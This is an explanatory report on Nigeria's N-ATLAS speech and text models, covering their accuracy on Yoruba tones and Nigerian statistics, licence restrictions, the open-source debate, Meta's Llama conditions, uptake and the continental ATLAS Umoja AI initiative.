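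The two rates are linked because a word with one wrong accent counts as a wrong word. If the model gets each tone right 72% of the time, independently of the others, it would get both tones of a two-syllable word right about 52% of the time (0.72 × 0.72). By this rough estimate, tone errors alone could make nearly half of all two-syllable words wrong. Abolade found many cases where the consonants and vowels were right but the tone was wrong. He did not report a second word error rate calculated without accents, which would have separated tone errors from consonant and vowel errors.

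The distinction matters for some uses. A reader can often work out an unaccented Yoruba word from the sentence around it. This is harder with proverbs, which use rare words and figurative language and often depend on tone for their meaning. They also differ from the everyday speech developers usually train these models on, so the decoder has less basis for predicting the next word. The test was otherwise easy, with practised readers, a good microphone and almost no background noise. The result is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary conversation, which could be higher or lower. It is still far from the accuracy of more than 80% that Awarri claimed to TechCabal.

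The comparison with MMS is hard to interpret. *WaxalNet* (2026), a study of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, found that MMS handled Yoruba tone marks and dotted letters much better than an unadapted Whisper model. MMS failed on conversation and modern loanwords, and its output tended towards formal or religious Yoruba. Abolade found that Awarri's fine-tuned Whisper model handled tones better than MMS, which suggests that the fine-tuning considerably improved Whisper's Yoruba spelling. He did not test this directly by running the original Whisper Small on the proverbs.

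An error rate of 95% also raises doubts about the set-up. MMS has a separate small set of weights for each language. The user must select the right set, and Abolade does not describe this step.

### Facts about Nigeria

A model that writes good Hausa can still get facts wrong, such as a country's birth rate. Afolabi and colleagues designed NaijaFacts, published in November 2026, to distinguish two causes of such errors. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions on population and health statistics in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Pidgin, then translated them into English. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Claude Opus 5, one of the eight, judged each answer right or wrong against official figures, including its own answers.

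Averaged over the eight models, accuracy on Nigerian questions fell from 20% in English to 11% in Yoruba. This nine-point drop is the "language effect", the accuracy a model loses when only the language changes. In English, average accuracy was 49% for the United Kingdom, 50% for the United States and 20% for Nigeria. This gap of about 30 points is the "knowledge effect", the accuracy a model loses when only the country changes.

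The scores of five of the models on the Nigerian questions, in per cent, were:

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba | Average without English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-ATLaS-LLM | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 9.2 |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 | 27.0 |

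N-ATLaS-LLM, which has 8 billion parameters, matched the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and beat the French model Mistral Large 3, which is larger still. It also did better in every language than Jacaranda Health's AfroLlama-V1, which is the same size and had no Igbo training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored three times as high as N-ATLaS-LLM but still answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly in any language.

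Missing facts were a bigger problem than language for N-ATLaS-LLM too, since it got 85 of the 100 questions wrong in English. Afolabi and colleagues repeated the test with questions in the Nigerian languages and answers in English. The average change was under two points in each language, so trouble composing an answer in Yoruba or Igbo was not the main cause of the errors. Trouble understanding the questions could still be a cause, because they were still in the Nigerian languages.

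With only 100 questions, small differences between scores can be due to chance. A score of 15% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 23%, and a score of 6% has one of roughly 3% to 13%. Afolabi and colleagues point out that the Igbo score is half the Hausa score despite equal numbers of training samples, but the gap is only six questions. The real uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest because 81 of the questions come from one report, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, and a model that had learned the survey's tables could answer many of them.

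That survey puts N-ATLaS-LLM at a particular disadvantage. The date in its prompt header implies that the underlying Llama's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the survey took place. The model could not have learned the results unless Awarri's fine-tuning text included them. It could still answer questions about the survey's design. All eight models, for example, correctly gave the age range of the women interviewed when asked in English.

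Afolabi and colleagues argue that outdated training data does not explain the results, because the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census. But only three questions were about that census.

Eleven questions are about the statistical system itself, such as what the abbreviation TFR (total fertility rate) means. The models answered 60% of these correctly, compared with 9% of the questions from the 2024 survey, so these eleven accounted for more than two-fifths of the average score.

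The researchers did not test the original Llama, so it is unknown whether Awarri's training added any knowledge of Nigeria. They also tested only statistics, which are an unusually hard kind of fact. On a separate set of English questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics but 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suspect this is because governments publish the figures in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from prose. They recommend having a model look up the official tables when it answers, rather than training it on more text.

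## Terms of use, reception and uptake, September 2025 to December 2026

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can download N-ATLaS-LLM for free after agreeing to share their contact details. Awarri publishes one set of terms for all five models on the same page. Users may run, change and redistribute the models for purposes such as research, teaching, accessibility, language preservation and civic projects. They may not use them for surveillance, discriminatory profiling, disinformation, or military and intelligence work. They must credit Awarri and the ministry, and openly report the models' accuracy, bias and limits.

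A project may have no more than 1,000 active users. Anyone who adapts a model must release the result under the same terms, and a renamed version must carry the suffix "Powered by Awarri". Awarri and the government can withdraw the rights of users who break these rules. Nigerian law applies, and the parties to a dispute agree to try mediation under Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Justice before going to court.

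The rule on commercial use is less clear. Awarri writes in its introduction that "commercial or large-scale enterprise use" needs a separate licence, and refers readers to the section on the user cap. But that section requires a licence only from organisations with more than 1,000 users. A company that charges 50 customers for translations would need a licence under the introduction but perhaps not under the section on the cap. TechCabal told readers that they needed a licence only for commercial products with more than 1,000 users.

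### A clinic that outgrows the free terms

Suppose a clinic in Kano offers patients a free Hausa chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and vaccinations, and 800 people use it in a typical month. The clinic is within the limit because Awarri counts individuals, so a patient who writes ten times counts once.

A vaccination campaign then brings the number of users to 1,200. The clinic passes Awarri's limit on the first day when more than 1,000 different people have used the chatbot in the previous 30 days. It then needs what Awarri calls a commercial licence, even though it charges nobody. The terms include no price and no grace period. The clinic can negotiate, turn away 200 patients or switch to another model. It could switch to Llama itself, since Meta's limit is 700 million users a month, but it would lose much of the Hausa that Awarri's training added.

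The clinic might also stay under the cap by changing who uses the model. Awarri counts only people who interact directly with the output, for example through an app or website. If five nurses used the model to draft answers and then spoke to patients themselves, the clinic could argue that it had five users. This would also let the nurses check the answers before patients heard them.

### Does "open-source" fit?

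The ministry called N-ATLAS open-source at the launch. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. N-ATLAS fails to meet the AI definition in several ways.

| What the definition requires | What N-ATLAS offers |
|---|---|
| Use for any purpose, without asking permission | A cap of 1,000 users, banned uses and a separate commercial licence |
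| A complete description of the training data, with a list of public datasets | A general description that names two web sources and no datasets |
| The complete code for preparing data, training and running the model | On the download page, sample code for running the text model |
| Trained parameters under approved terms | Downloadable parameters under the restrictions above |
| Freedom to modify and share for any purpose | Freedom to modify and share within the same restrictions |

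The definition allows licences to require that adapted versions keep the same terms. It also allows developers to withhold training data that they cannot legally share, provided they describe it in detail.

The Open Source Initiative has not ruled on N-ATLAS. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, it says it reviews legal documents, not individual AI systems. But it had already rejected the licences of the Llama 3 series in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, because Meta restricts who may use the models and for what. Awarri built its text model on a model from that series and added tighter restrictions.

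N-ATLAS is therefore open-weight rather than open-source. Awarri disclosed the restrictions and describes its licence as "inspired by" the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, with additional limits. Either of those licences would let the Kano clinic serve a million patients without asking permission. TechCabal called the user limit "not unusual in the open-source world". Other open-weight models, including Llama, have such limits, but they are incompatible with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

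There is a reasonable case for a cap, because Tijani had conceded that donations could not sustain the project, and licence fees from large users could help pay for its upkeep. However, Awarri does not give this reason in the terms, and a limit of 1,000 would affect many small charities long before it affected a bank.

### What Awarri owes Meta

Meta requires developers who distribute a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 to begin the model's name with "Llama", display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website or in the documentation, pass on a copy of Meta's licence, and include a notice file with Meta's copyright line. Meta set nearly the same conditions for the original Llama 3, except that the name must begin with "Llama 3" and the displayed text is "Built with Meta Llama 3".

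The name N-ATLaS-LLM does not comply with either licence. Awarri credits Llama as the base model, but its download page has neither the "Built with" line nor Meta's licence. Awarri may have met those conditions elsewhere, since Meta accepts the line on any related website, and the licence and notice could be among the model's files, which users can open only after sharing their contact details. Meta, which TechCabal listed among the project's backers, could also have waived the naming rule privately, but Awarri's terms mention no waiver. Other developers have not followed the rule strictly either. AfriqueLlama-8B, which started from Llama 3.1, has "Llama" in the middle of its name rather than at the start.

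The omission matters most to people who build on N-ATLAS, because a developer who read only Awarri's terms would not know that Meta's conditions also apply. If the Kano clinic adapted the text model and shared its version with other hospitals, it would have to follow both sets of terms, and that version's name would have to start with "Llama" and end with "Powered by Awarri".

The permitted uses of N-ATLaS-LLM's output also depend on which version of Llama Awarri used. Under the Llama 3 licence, developers may not use the model's output to improve language models outside the Llama 3 family. Meta dropped this ban in the Llama 3.1 licence. A researcher could probably use N-ATLaS-LLM to generate Hausa training text for a different model under the Llama 3.1 licence, but not under the Llama 3 licence. The Llama 3.1 licence probably applies, given the technical evidence about the base model.

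### Praise and doubts

Much of the early coverage treated the release as a national achievement. A contributor to IET EngX, a British engineering institution's community site, wrote that Nigerians had long faced the question of whether their engineers could match global standards, and that N-ATLAS was changing the discussion. Techsoma, an African technology news site, wrongly reported that Nigeria had built its own foundation model "from scratch".

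In *Giving AI a Nigerian accent*, an opinion piece for the Nigerian news site TheCable, Agaka praised N-ATLAS as a response to "digital colonialism" and to assistants that mispronounce "Enugu" and "Ibadan". He wrote that the model was already in practical use, but his examples were things that government offices, broadcasters and schools "can" do with it, and he named no organisation that had done them. He also cautioned that covering more of Nigeria's languages would take a great deal of data, that the project would need lasting funding and public trust, and that global technology companies were adding African languages too.

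The most detailed criticism came from a TechCabal column published days after the launch, which warned that N-ATLAS could become "a symbolic achievement rather than a catalyst". The project's value depends on developers who can turn the files into products, and they need computing power, data for their own field and money. The column judged government support for research modest, at 20 papers over 18 months in a country of more than 200 million people. It added that startups without steady funding might struggle to commercialise their work once they passed the 1,000-user limit.

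Afariogun, Awarri's lead engineer, accepted that the infrastructure was inadequate but said Nigeria would fall further behind if it waited for data centres before building software. In a second article, TechCabal pointed out that broadband penetration was just under 50%. Afariogun replied that Awarri had plans to reach people without smartphones or a stable connection, but that the first adopters would be smartphone owners, developers and startups.

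The developers TechCabal interviewed were more hopeful, though they described the same obstacles. Zainab Tairu, a language-technology engineer, had struggled to find data for a project on managing medication. She welcomed a local model but said researchers still had to collect their own datasets. Joshua Firima, co-founder of the voice-AI company KrosAI, wanted grants for developers, privacy safeguards, and services that people could reach by telephone or WhatsApp. One of his examples was crop advice in Tiv, a language of central Nigeria that N-ATLAS does not support.

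Bilesanmi Faruk, chief technology officer of the Lagos education company Lena, had already connected the Yoruba and Nigerian English speech models to a microphone for live translation and was adding them to Lena's offline learning app for children in rural areas. He valued being able to adapt a model instead of paying for access to a commercial one, but said graphics processors and cloud services were often too expensive for small teams. He also asked for better documentation and community support.

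Faruk's project is a good answer to TechCabal's question of why Nigeria should build its own model when ChatGPT exists. A school without internet access can use a model stored on a local machine, but not one that runs only on a company's servers. Afariogun argued that ChatGPT can attempt Yoruba but "not as a Nigerian would", and that it struggles with Nigerian accents. Stronger commercial models have since appeared, and GPT-5.6 led in the NaijaFacts test, but that result does not settle his point because the test did not cover accent or idiom.

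### How many people use it?

In August 2026 Hugging Face showed the following figures for the text model:

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Downloads in the previous month | 259 |
| Spaces (web apps hosted on Hugging Face) that use the model | 18 |
| Quantised copies | 6 |
| Adapters | 2 |

Developers make a quantised copy by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At four bits instead of sixteen, the weights would shrink to about 4 gigabytes, small enough for many laptops. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original file.

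These numbers suggest a small group of people experimenting with the model, but they are a poor measure of its use. Hugging Face counts file requests, not people. A server that reloads the model every morning can add 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloads it once and serves hundreds of customers adds one. The 259 downloads also exclude the four speech models, which have their own pages and were the part of N-ATLAS that Lena used. The number of Spaces is also hard to interpret, because a Space may be a working service or a student's abandoned test.

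No hosting service in Hugging Face's network offered the text model in August 2026, although the model's page showed 19 requests for hosting. Developers therefore had to use their own hardware or rent it, the expense Faruk described.

Adekunle gave a larger figure in July 2026, telling journalists that N-ATLAS had attracted about 5,000 developers since its launch, as Nnamani reported in *FG, partners unveil pan-African AI platform to promote indigenous languages* (2026). At 259 downloads a month, the text model would have had only about 2,600 downloads in those ten months. Both figures could be right, because downloads may have been higher just after the launch and many developers may have wanted only the speech models. "Attracted" could also include everyone who submitted contact details. Adekunle did not explain how he got the number or say how many of the developers had finished a product.

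Lena's app is the clearest public example of a product using N-ATLAS, though it was still in development when TechCabal described it. No Nigerian government service is publicly known to run on the models, although the ministry had presented them as a basis for such services. No organisation is publicly known to have bought a commercial licence.

### No second version, and more competition

In its terms, Awarri promised periodic updates, and its plans for later versions included support for longer texts and more languages. In August 2026 the model card still described version 1.0 of September 2025, and by December there was no public sign of a second version or an added language.

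Other African companies were moving faster. By March 2026 the Nigerian startup Intron had expanded its speech platform, Sahara, to 57 languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin, according to TechCabal's *Nigerian AI startup Intron expands speech recognition platform to 57 languages*. In August it added Igbo and Hausa voice generation and support for speakers who switch between English and an African language mid-sentence, according to Whitehead's *Intron's Sahara v2.5 Handles Mid-Sentence Language Switching* (2026). N-ATLAS handles such switching poorly and cannot generate speech.

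N-ATLaS-LLM also gained a new competitor in October, when the South African startup Vambo AI released MORENA, an open-weight text model for 12 African languages (Whitehead, 2026, *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch*). MORENA has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as N-ATLaS-LLM, but Vambo AI trained it from scratch instead of adapting a foreign model.

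### ATLAS Umoja AI

On 23 July 2026 Tijani told an African Telecommunications Union conference in Abuja that Nigeria and its partners would expand N-ATLAS into a continental "ATLAS Network". He invited all the union's member states to join (Nnamani 2026, *Nigeria unveils continental AI initiative ATLAS Network*).

The next day the GSMA (2026), the international association of mobile network operators, announced the project as ATLAS Umoja AI. It listed the digital ministries of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo as partners, along with four companies: Awarri, Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha. Nnamani's report of the launch had named four founding countries, omitting Benin. Adekunle explained that ATLAS now stood for "African Tongues and Languages at Scale", and that *umoja* is Swahili for "unity".

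The GSMA sees the project as a way to bring more people online. Angela Wamola, its head of Africa, said that services in everyday languages would help overcome poor digital skills and a lack of relevant local content, two of the biggest barriers to internet use. Adekunle stressed control, arguing that reliance on foreign AI places African data under other countries' laws and lets the economic value leave the continent. N-ATLAS only partly solves that problem. An organisation can run it on its own computers and keep its users' data in the country, but Awarri depended on American models and cloud services.

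The new project takes its name and political backing from N-ATLAS, and Awarri promised to contribute "lessons" from it. The GSMA did not mention any transfer of the models, the LangEasy recordings or the training text. Sharing the unpublished recordings could be especially useful, because other teams could train better speech models on them.

If the partners build on the N-ATLAS models themselves, the licence could be an obstacle. Under the current terms, a Kenyan team that adapted the text model to Swahili would be bound by the 1,000-user cap and would have to use the "Powered by Awarri" suffix and take disputes to Nigerian mediators and courts. Awarri and the ministry could avoid this by offering partners a different licence.

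The partners agreed to share expertise, datasets and good practice, and to attract investment. In its announcement, the GSMA gave no budget, deadline, list of languages or plan for a particular model. Before ATLAS Umoja, Zindi, which runs data-science competitions, had organised a related GSMA-backed challenge in which participants submitted 42,000 attacks on AI systems. The results had become a public safety test in eight African languages, according to Tech.Africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push*. ATLAS Umoja had no publicly known model or dataset of its own by December 2026.
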